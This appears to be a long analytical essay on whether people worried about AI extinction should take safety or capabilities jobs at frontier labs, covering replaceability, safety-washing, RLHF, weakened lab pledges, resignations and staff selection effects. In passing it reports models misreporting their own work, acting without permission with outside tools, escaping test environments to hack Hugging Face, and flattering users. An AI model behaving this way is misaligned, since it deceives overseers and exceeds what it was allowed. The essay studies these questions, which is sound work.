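*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes people who believe that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Altman reasoned similarly in 2015. In the model, an inevitable race means that q is zero, so the total risk is R. That is a good reason not to campaign for a pause, but it doesn't justify capabilities work, because work that makes the race more dangerous does the most harm when there is no chance of a pause.

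The conclusion follows only if helping lowers R, and inevitability alone doesn't establish that. Mowshowitz says that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". Alexander offers Plan C as one. Vitalik thinks Plan C is functionally the same as openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who believe they are the good side build powerful AI as fast as they can. That goes too far, because Plan C, unlike open racing, includes a halt. But a pretraining engineer would do the same work under either plan until the halt came.

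Another reason people have offered is that capabilities work is good training for alignment research, which AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists among the arguments against trying to slow progress. This argument could justify a short apprenticeship in capabilities work much more easily than a career in it.

Even if someone is bound to build superintelligence eventually, the date may not be fixed, and a year's delay could lower R if researchers used it well. If one person can't change the date, that person probably can't do much to keep a careful company ahead by working there either.

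## Whether safety staff lower the risk or speed the race

The comparison between campaigning and lab work assumed that a safety researcher makes the race a little less dangerous. Some critics think the researcher makes it more dangerous, because safety research can help a lab sell its models, attract staff and reassure politicians. If they are right, a worried person who takes a safety job at a frontier lab adds to the danger, even if there is no chance of a pause.

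The benefits are easiest to see in finished products. Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In a farewell letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*, he listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production" among the team's successes. Only Anthropic can build such defences into Claude, even if an outsider invents them. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* adds that Sharma wrote what he described as one of the company's first safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

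Good practices can also spread between companies. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and in his November essay he explains how recruitment drives it. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. That sounds plausible, though the evidence is Amodei's own account of how rivals reacted. He also admits that Anthropic can influence rivals more when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

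Staff can also warn the public, as Hubinger did in September. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei that month whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject and called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Companies can also be slow to disclose specific incidents. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, a BBC report reposted by lamplighter (2026), describes incidents involving OpenAI's models in June that the public heard about only in late September.

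### The argument that inside safety work does net harm

Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) gives four reasons for thinking that a safety researcher at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic does more harm than good.

Ellen's broadest reason is that safety researchers can't catch up. Other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more outside systems, so the possible interactions multiply faster than anyone can check them. Ten connected tools form 45 pairs that might interact badly, and a hundred form 4,950. This would make safety research futile, but only the other three reasons could show that it does harm.

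Safety staff can speed the race because their research also helps capabilities work. Techniques for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions help engineers turn it into a product, and a researcher who studies a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of building it. Managers under commercial pressure can also order safety researchers to work on products and fire anyone who refuses. Ellen had heard third-hand, but couldn't confirm, that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on its Gemini models.

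The remaining reason is what Ellen calls "safety-washing". A lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers to capabilities work and makes a better impression on politicians and customers.

Ellen also criticised the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for advertising lab jobs. One of its staff replied in the comments that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. 80,000 Hours had already argued in its guidance that many lab roles could mainly reduce risk, and that a lot of work which makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous. It gave aligning existing language models as an example. It also told readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

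Ellen objected that many people would click on an advert without reading the warnings. That is a fair complaint about the job board, but it doesn't show that safety research is harmful. 80,000 Hours removed one advert that Ellen flagged, for a software job on a "human data" team, because the role looked closer to capabilities work than it had in the original posting. Human data teams typically collect the judgements that models learn from, and people in AI safety have argued for years about whether such work sped up the race.

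### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula.

In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each clip a score, r, that fits the person's choices:

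P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the reward model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. The system then learns to do whatever scores highly. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The method also works on written answers. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November it released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, and its success set off a rush of investment. Critics say safety researchers had developed the method that turned an awkward text predictor into a product. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed in early 2023 that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as roughly $10 billion of extra investment.

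Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published in January 2023. In the discussion that followed, he argued that a chatbot trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change when they discovered what it could do.

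Some of the evidence supports Christiano. OpenAI's 2022 tests included models trained only on examples, and people preferred these to GPT-3, though they liked the RLHF models more. Google had already built LaMDA, a convincing chatbot, without reinforcement learning. Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of speeding up the race, but ChatGPT came out a few months later. RLHF probably brought the commercial boom forward, but more likely by months than years.

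Safety gained something useful but limited in return. RLHF made models less likely to produce abuse or help with crimes. However, people can reward only the answers they can judge, so the method becomes less reliable as models overtake the people rating them. It can also teach models to flatter, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. Sharma later studied this fault, known as sycophancy, at Anthropic. RLHF looks like a poor trade to someone who mainly fears superintelligence.

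Safety work that a company would pay for even if nobody there feared extinction will probably get done anyway. A worried researcher can add more by working on problems that matter mainly for much more capable systems.

### How replaceability changes the answer

Replaceability matters for jobs as well as projects. Suppose a lab is hiring someone to test its models for dangerous behaviour. Ana, who fears extinction, would remove 5 units of risk. Ben, the next-best candidate, would remove 3. Having a tester also makes the lab look responsible, which helps it race and adds 4 units of risk.

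| Who takes the job | Risk removed by testing | Risk added through reputation | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 unit less risk |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 1 unit more risk |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | No change |

If Ben would otherwise take the job, Ana lowers the risk by 2 units by taking it, not by 5 or by 1. This would be true even if the harm from the lab's reputation were 10 units, because that harm occurs whoever does the job. It would then be better if nobody took the job, but as long as Ben is willing, Ana still lowers the risk by taking it in his place. She should turn it down, though, if she could remove 3 units by working for an independent tester that couldn't otherwise fill the post.

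A commenter on Ellen's post argued, much as Halberstadt later did, that less worried people would fill any safety jobs that worried people refused. The commenter added that safety-washing would be almost as effective anyway, and thought even taking a capabilities job was probably good on balance. Capabilities engineers may see dangerous developments that a lab hides from its safety team, and colleagues may find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than someone whose whole job is safety.

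Coxon's case gives this some support. He worked on pretraining, and his warning reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). But he got that attention by leaving, after three years of helping to make models more capable. That work did little harm only if someone else would have done it about as well.

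Ellen replied that looking only at individual decisions misses what a community can do together. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and explained why, many people might start to see the work as something to restrict. Ellen would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs.

In the example, a boycott would leave the lab with Ben, who would remove less of the risk than Ana. But if the boycott also damaged the lab's reputation enough to cut the added risk from 4 units to 1, Ben's work would lower the risk by 2 units overall, a better result than Ana's. Ellen's strategy works if the damage to the lab's reputation outweighs the loss of good safety staff. That seems unlikely unless the boycott is large and public, because most customers choose a model for what it can do and may never hear who refused to work on it.

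### What happened to the labs' promises

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. This was a large commitment, but the amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%.

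Even so, the team apparently never got it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI closed the team that month. Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote when he left that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", according to The Deep Dive. Commercial pressure may not have been the only cause, since his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier.

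This is strong evidence for Ellen's view of safety-washing. OpenAI got favourable publicity as soon as it made the promise, and the team couldn't force the company to keep it. The team still produced useful research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weak model trained a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. The stronger model often did better than its supervisor, but not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. Researchers anywhere could build on those results after the team had gone.

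The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is weaker evidence. OpenAI created this small team in September 2024, mainly to explain the company's mission to its staff and the public. The company called the closure a routine reorganisation and moved most members to other jobs. Despite the team's name, losing it probably had little effect on technical alignment research.

Anthropic weakened a more important promise the same month. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed this pledge. Faisal (2026) writes in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that the change came in the policy's third version. Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if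 competitors were racing ahead. Alexander later defended Plan C with a similar argument.

The old pledge gave safety staff a written rule to point to if managers wanted to continue. Under the new policy, they have to persuade the managers, who can weigh the danger against the disadvantages of falling behind. The weaker policy could also spread to other companies, as the 2023 policy did, because rivals now have less reason to keep their own strict promises.

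### What stopped models in 2026

Labs stopped or delayed some of their work in the second half of 2026, but safety staff clearly caused only one of those decisions. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

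In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model could do more than its predecessors without human help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

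An outsider would have struggled to find these faults before the launch, and OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready. The heavy scrutiny OpenAI faced after a summer of accidents probably helped the researchers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked the company to reconsider releasing the previous model, welcomed the decision but said that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants".

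The race continued after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1. The company said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The researchers who blocked GPT-6.1 could therefore help make a more powerful successor fit to sell. Their work would reduce the risk if it removed the model's tendency to deceive, but could increase the risk if it only taught the model to hide that tendency from their tests.

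The pause in August had a different cause. Axios reports that OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development because its agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Huamani adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations that summer, after models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Safety staff may have helped decide what to stop and when to restart, but the accidents forced the decision. The escapes happened during testing, which safety staff rely on to find dangers, so an evaluation can itself endanger the public if the lab doesn't contain the model properly.

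It is harder to say why Anthropic let in outside evaluators. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Anthropic announced the decision on 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts. Anthropic was also under pressure from Congress. On 2 September, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) had written to Amodei that the company's answers about security incidents involving its models were "insufficient". He said Anthropic had failed to release the logs he asked for, or to say how often a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container in the past year.

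The acceleration of AI research also worried Amodei, so the staff who assessed it for Anthropic's August safety report may have influenced him. But an accident, a resignation and questions from Congress all came within a few weeks, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered. By November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and Amodei wrote that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry.

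Anthropic's delayed training run looks most like a decision to put safety first. Amodei said the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January because it wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He denies that any incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym. He could extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

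*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment. Ellen had warned that managers would move safety researchers into product work, but here they did the reverse. The benefit will depend on whether those people stay in their new jobs once training starts and whether Anthropic hires others to fill their old ones.

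Amodei didn't say who proposed the delay. Someone had to judge that the company's alignment methods weren't good enough for the next model, and safety staff were the obvious people to do it. They probably influenced the decision, but the public evidence shows only that the chief executive made it. The attack on Hugging Face may also have made him more willing to listen.

The most promising safety jobs for a worried researcher are therefore those that produce evidence a manager would find hard to ignore, such as proof that a model deceives its users. Even then, the company must be willing to act on it. The harm Ellen describes is more likely in jobs that mainly make a model pleasant to use or help the company advertise how careful it is.

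### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer sure the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He explained why in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November and revised the letter on 1 December.

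Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company still attracts altruistic people. He worries about their belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, because anyone who holds it has an unselfish reason to keep the company ahead, and can justify giving up a safety measure if keeping it would mean falling behind. He was disturbed by how strong the case for a safety measure had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

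Zarkesh describes how the company's aims changed. At first its leaders weren't sure they should do capabilities research at all. Later they wanted to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually they came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He includes the weakened pledge to halt among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably by pushing the frontier forward and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. It has also helped Chinese companies, which can train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. He also thinks Anthropic's distrust of China and of its competitors has made cooperation harder.

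Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's case for pushing ahead depends on its rivals being less trustworthy, which gives its staff a reason to go on thinking badly of them. He writes that the more charitable the company becomes towards competitors, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". If he is right, safety teams can speed up the race without helping to build any products, because capabilities staff can cite them as proof that the company deserves to win.

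The letter is the considered opinion of one former employee, and he can't observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. Zarkesh also credits the company for its published alignment research, the outside evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of capabilities researchers to safety. The delay is evidence against the strongest version of his argument, since Anthropic accepted a risk of falling behind, but the company could still be too reluctant to do so in other cases.

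Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal. The closest thing to an answer is the essay Amodei published four days after the letter first appeared, though he doesn't present it as a reply. He says Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in balancing its influence over rivals against the speed it adds to the field. But he thinks the company's record supports the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

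Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly. He praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity figures in November without any promise that rivals would do the same, and calls this "a true olive branch". He warns that Anthropic might find reasonable objections to any shared limit and be unable to tell whether its real motive was to protect its lead.

Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures but objected to basing a limit on them, so his response fits both the hope and the warning. His objection may well be correct, since Zarkesh himself calls the measure only a very rough guide to the harm a model can do. Anthropic could propose a better limit that would slow its own models at least as much as OpenAI's, to show that it isn't just protecting its lead.

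## Who remains in the labs, and what they come to believe

When someone like Zarkesh leaves a lab because of its effect on the world, the average level of worry among its staff falls slightly. If enough worried people leave and others refuse to join, the work passes to people who fear it less. This selection argument is one of the most common reasons for staying, and Halberstadt relies on it when he urges worried engineers to take alignment jobs.

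The economist Albert Hirschman described the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). The people who care most about quality, and would complain the loudest, are often the first to leave. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to force an improvement had switched to lorries, and public money allowed the railways to manage without their business.

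In Hirschman's account, loyalty helps because it delays exit and gives complaints time to work. But managers also take a complaint more seriously if they think the person making it might leave. Worried staff should therefore have the most influence when they are willing to leave but don't do so straight away.

Hirschman also described a trap that fits AI closely. A customer who gives up on a railway no longer suffers from its delays, but a researcher who quits a lab can still die in a catastrophe the lab causes. The researcher may therefore stay to prevent the worst, and become more certain that they can't leave as the lab gets worse. Hirschman was writing during the Vietnam War, when American officials who privately opposed the war kept their posts. Some became the government's resident doubters, and colleagues listened to them politely but discounted their objections because they were predictable.

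Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to beliefs in his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. When a gas cools by evaporation, the fastest atoms escape and take more than their share of the energy, so the remaining gas is colder. Yudkowsky used this to explain why a cult can become more fanatical after its prophecy fails. The members with the most doubts leave, so the average member is more devout, though nobody has become more convinced. Fewer people are also left to argue with the believers. In an AI lab, the more alarmed employees would leave, so the remaining staff would be less worried on average.

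### How resignations and growth change a lab

In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 staff, 300 are worried about extinction. Ninety of the worried staff quit, and the lab replaces them from applicants of whom 10% are worried. Nine of the new hires are therefore worried, which brings the total to 219 and lowers the worried share of staff from 30% to 21.9%.

To restore the old share of worried staff, the people resigning would have to persuade 81 of the 781 unworried staff, or about one in ten. That would be hard, since the unworried staff have seen much of the same evidence and are less alarmed by it. But it could happen if those leaving explain their reasons well and a serious accident has just made everyone more willing to listen.

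Recruiting from a more worried pool of applicants wouldn't help much. If 30% of applicants were worried, the same share as in the original staff, the worried share of staff would still fall to 23.7%, because most of the drop comes from losing 90 worried people rather than from who replaces them.

Growth can lower the share of worried staff more than resignations do. Suppose nobody quits, but the lab expands to 5,300 people, about Anthropic's size in the autumn of 2026, and hires from the same pool. It would then have 730 worried staff, or just under 14%. That drop is twice the one caused by the 90 resignations. Anthropic has grown even faster. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls about forty people in its San Francisco office when he started in late 2022.

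In the example, growth lowers the share of worried staff but more than doubles their number. The number matters for a petition or a threatened walkout. The share probably matters more to daily life in the company, because it affects what a new employee hears at lunch and how many people in a meeting will support a delay.

When a lab is growing, resignations can also help by attracting worried applicants. Suppose the lab loses its 90 worried people, replaces them, and then hires 1,000 more. If news of the resignations raises the worried share of these new hires from 10% to about 18%, the lab ends up with as many worried staff as if nobody had quit. But if the news leads worried people not to apply, and their share drops to 5%, only 13.5% of the larger staff will be worried, compared with 20% if nobody had quit. Decisions not to apply can therefore matter as much as resignations in a company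 that is hiring quickly, though nobody reports on them.

### Who left, and where they went

The best-known departures began with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another founder of deep learning, who left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. Fortune (2026) reports that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. A year later, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* adds that a handful of other safety staff followed.

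Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He told the press that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", and the New York Post (2024) reports that he put the chance of AI destroying or severely harming humanity at 70%. That August he estimated that OpenAI had started the year with about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI, and that about 16 remained.

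Another cluster of departures came in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counts at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, including Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. In the late summer and autumn, Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon left Anthropic, and David Robinson left OpenAI. Robinson had spent three and a half years there and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier model releases. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that companies like OpenAI should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Instead, he wrote, he and his colleagues rushed from one release to the next and had little time to think about fundamental changes.

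Not all of these people left because they feared extinction. CNN (2026) quotes a researcher who left OpenAI in February over its technology's "potential for manipulating users". On 5 October *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) summarises the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers deserting their own companies?"). Some of the eight had feared losing control of the technology, some had objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment and social upheaval better from outside.

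A list of famous resignations therefore includes people who left for reasons that had little to do with the selection argument. It also omits anyone who left quietly, and some of those people had contracts that discouraged them from speaking. In a 2024 reply on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic said that it had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It was removing these terms and said it would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Unlike OpenAI, it had never threatened anyone's vested shares.

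Some of the leavers went to other companies that build AI.

| Who | Left | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Founded an AI company, Safe Superintelligence |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Jeff Wu, of the Superalignment team | OpenAI, 2024 | Joined Anthropic, then left that too |
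| Miles Brundage, head of policy research | OpenAI, October 2024 | Founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Planned to study poetry |
| Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Joined the independent tester METR |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Left the industry |

When Leike and Wu moved, OpenAI lost two worried people to Anthropic, but the industry as a whole had as many as before. The same sorting happens when candidates turn down other labs because Anthropic seems more responsible. Anyone who accepts Plan C might welcome this, because it gathers worried people in the company they hope will use its lead well. But it also leaves other labs with fewer people who would object to a dangerous release, and one of those labs may get to superintelligence first.

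Company-wide figures fit this picture but don't measure motives. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Better pay, interesting work or a rising share price could explain much of this.

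Selection requires worried people to leave faster than everyone else. If a fifth of the worried staff and a fifth of the unworried staff left the invented lab over two years, the departures alone wouldn't change the worried share. A rough comparison with real departures is possible only for OpenAI in 2024. By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of its long-term safety staff left within about eight months, while about a third of all its hires left within two years, judging by SignalFire's figure. Safety staff seem to have left much faster. However, Kokotajlo's count is one former employee's estimate for a small group, and OpenAI had closed the team that many of them worked in, so some left jobs they couldn't have kept.

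Even after those losses, researchers at OpenAI raised the concerns that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 in September 2026. Either enough worried people had stayed or joined since, or people who weren't especially afraid of extinction objected to a model that misreported its own work. The second explanation is quite possible, and it suggests that the selection argument is limited, since people don't need a high P(doom) to block a model that misleads its users, though they may need one to insist on stopping a model that seems to work perfectly.

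### Pay, status and colleagues

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that people who stay to keep a lab honest are fooling themselves. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she tells them to "wake up and quit". She argues that one worried person who joins a company of a thousand has no chance of influencing it when it has duties to its investors and rivals to beat, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way".

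She doesn't think this was always so. In 2016 she favoured getting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when the company was small and its culture was still forming. She thinks that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT came out, because the labs then had a valuable product and competitors to beat.

If Elmore is right, worried people who stay at a lab don't stay worried for long. If nobody in the invented lab quit, but one in ten of the worried staff stopped worrying each year, 219 of the original 300 would still be worried after three years, the same number as after the 90 resignations. The selection argument covers what a lab loses when worried people leave, but it assumes that they would have remained worried.

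The most obvious way a job could change someone's mind is through money. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports that the average employee's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $40 million at the price of its share offering. The typical employee probably has far less, because the average is raised by an estimated 598 employees, about 11% of the staff, who weren't founders but had become worth at least $100 million each. Still, many people there have enough money at stake to want to believe the company is good for the world.

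Wealth can also make it easier to leave a lab. An engineer who has received several million dollars in shares doesn't need the salary, so pay is most likely to keep people there in their first few years, when they are also getting used to the company's outlook.

Giving the money away removes only part of the temptation. When Vendrov was about to join Anthropic, a recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his shares, as all the co-founders had done. He said yes, though he wasn't sure whether the offer depended on it. People who make such a pledge gain less personally, but a higher share price still means more money for causes they care about, which gives them a reason to think well of the company. A commenter on Elmore's post reasoned this way, calculating that lab staff could do more good by donating $100,000 a year to a shrimp welfare charity than by quitting.

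Vendrov's memoir, which covers autumn 2022 to spring 2023, describes the influence of colleagues better than that of money. He had been unsure about the job until a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. He now thinks that was when he decided to join. By November he doubted that training polite assistants would lead to safe superintelligence, and he was disappointed that the company was pursuing dull commercial uses to pay for bigger models. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders took criticism well, and he knew he had a weakness for grand theories, so, he writes, "I swallow my doubts."

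A month later a friend told Vendrov that he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, and thought the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments about it, so he worked harder and looked for better ones. Vendrov stresses that he held a junior job, kept few notes and remembers the emotional moments best, so his account is weak evidence about Anthropic in general. It is more useful as a description of how a sincere person can go along with something they doubt because they trust people who argue better than they do, even though nobody has bribed or threatened them.

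Several of the people *New York Magazine* interviewed described similar pressures. According to 不懂经, Coxon said that his work at first felt like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. He also thought that staying in a lab was a way of coping with helplessness, because watching the next model being trained makes people feel a little safer. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher who compared leaving to giving up a nationality and wondered who would protect him afterwards.

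Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from inside. He said its leaders were very good at listening to everyone and agreeing with them, but then did practically nothing. They treated him much as American officials had treated the doubters Hirschman wrote about. An employee in that position may feel influential for years, because managers do listen.

Wu, who had worked for both companies, thought that OpenAI justified the race by dwelling on the benefits of AI and playing down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic talked openly about the risks but needed to believe that its competitors were evil. If he is right, someone at Anthropic could remain as afraid of AI as when they joined and still come round to building it faster, because their beliefs about OpenAI or China had changed. This is close to Zarkesh's complaint, and it means that asking staff for their P(doom) could miss the change that matters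 most.

### Staff who resisted

Alexander has replied to this sort of criticism that lab staff have often quit at great cost to themselves. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. OpenAI let him keep the shares after its policy became public.

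These cases disprove the claim in Elmore's title that anyone who joins "will be corrupted", but they don't show how common resistance is. People who give up a fortune make the news, while those who stay for the money rarely say so and may sincerely believe they have a better reason. We could therefore see ten dramatic resignations whether a lab changes hardly anyone's mind or changes hundreds.

Worry can also grow inside a lab. The eight people in the interviews had known about the danger when they joined, and some had joined because of it. 不懂经 concludes that they lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Coxon became more frightened as he learned what the next models might be able to do. Hours before he resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were "moving too fast", though he was not sure, according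 to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). People in the labs see new abilities before anyone else, which could alarm them even as their pay discourages alarm.

In the discussion under Elmore's post, one commenter said the idea that lab work inevitably corrupts people didn't match their impression of lab staff. Another cautioned against complacency, pointing out that any influence one person has is received by someone else, so it can't be true that nearly everyone in a company influences others more than they are influenced. The same commenter suggested that people who take a lab job keep friends outside it and plan in advance how they will check whether their views have changed. These precautions take little effort, and the plan is more useful if someone outside the company has a copy.

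When somebody asked Elmore what would happen if many worried staff left the labs and less worried people took their jobs, she thought almost nothing would change, because the companies would follow their own plans either way. If she is right, the invented lab's fall from 30% to 21.9% is calculated correctly but unimportant, because the selection argument works only if worried staff affect what a lab does.

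That seems too dismissive of insiders, given what happened to GPT-6.1. But Elmore's main concern is that lab jobs keep people from speaking out, because they have signed agreements, want to stay employable or defer to their friends. Another commenter replied that a lab job can give people more expertise and a better platform. Hubinger's warning in September supports this, since far fewer people would have noticed it if he had worked somewhere unknown.

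The same pressures affect people outside the labs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which nearly every safety researcher around San Francisco has close friends or partners who work in the same office or at a frontier lab. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Someone who leaves a lab for a nonprofit may therefore keep hearing the same opinions from friends and partners. Campaigners face pressures of their own, since a person who gives up a fortune to join a campaign has a motive to believe the sacrifice was necessary and will work with people who agree. A campaign group can also go through evaporative cooling, becoming more extreme if its more moderate members drift away.

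### Telling selection from persuasion

Suppose an outsider surveyed the hypothetical lab twice and found that the share of worried staff had dropped from 30% to 21.9%. Very different events could have caused that drop.

| What happened | Worried staff at the end | What the original 1,000 people would say |
|---|---|---|
| 90 worried staff quit and the lab replaced them | 219 of 1,000 | Nobody changed their mind |
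| 81 worried staff stopped worrying and nobody left | 219 of 1,000 | More than a quarter of the worried changed their mind |
| The lab hired 680 more people and nobody left | 368 of 1,680 | Nobody changed their mind |

The remedy depends on the explanation. If worried people are leaving, a campaign urging them to quit makes the lab less cautious, at least at first. If they are changing their minds, urging them to stay only delays the loss of caution, and they may do more good by leaving while they are still worried. If the company is simply growing, persuading more worried people to apply might be most useful.

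Finding out would require following the same people over time. An outside body could ask new employees how likely they think a catastrophe is within a fixed period, then ask again every year and when they leave. It should also ask how much they trust their own company and its rivals, to detect the change that Wu described. The answers would have to be confidential, and the survey should include people who turned down job offers. An event like the attack on Hugging Face may alarm everyone, so if worry rises among a lab's staff but rises faster among similar people elsewhere, the lab could still be calming its staff.

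Some recent events could help separate the influence of money from that of colleagues. People who joined Anthropic a few months apart may have received shares worth very different amounts, though they sit in the same meetings. If those with more valuable shares became less worried about AI risk, money would be the most likely cause. The staff whom Anthropic moved from frontier work to safety projects changed colleagues but kept the same employer. A survey before and after the move could have shown whether their new colleagues affected their views.

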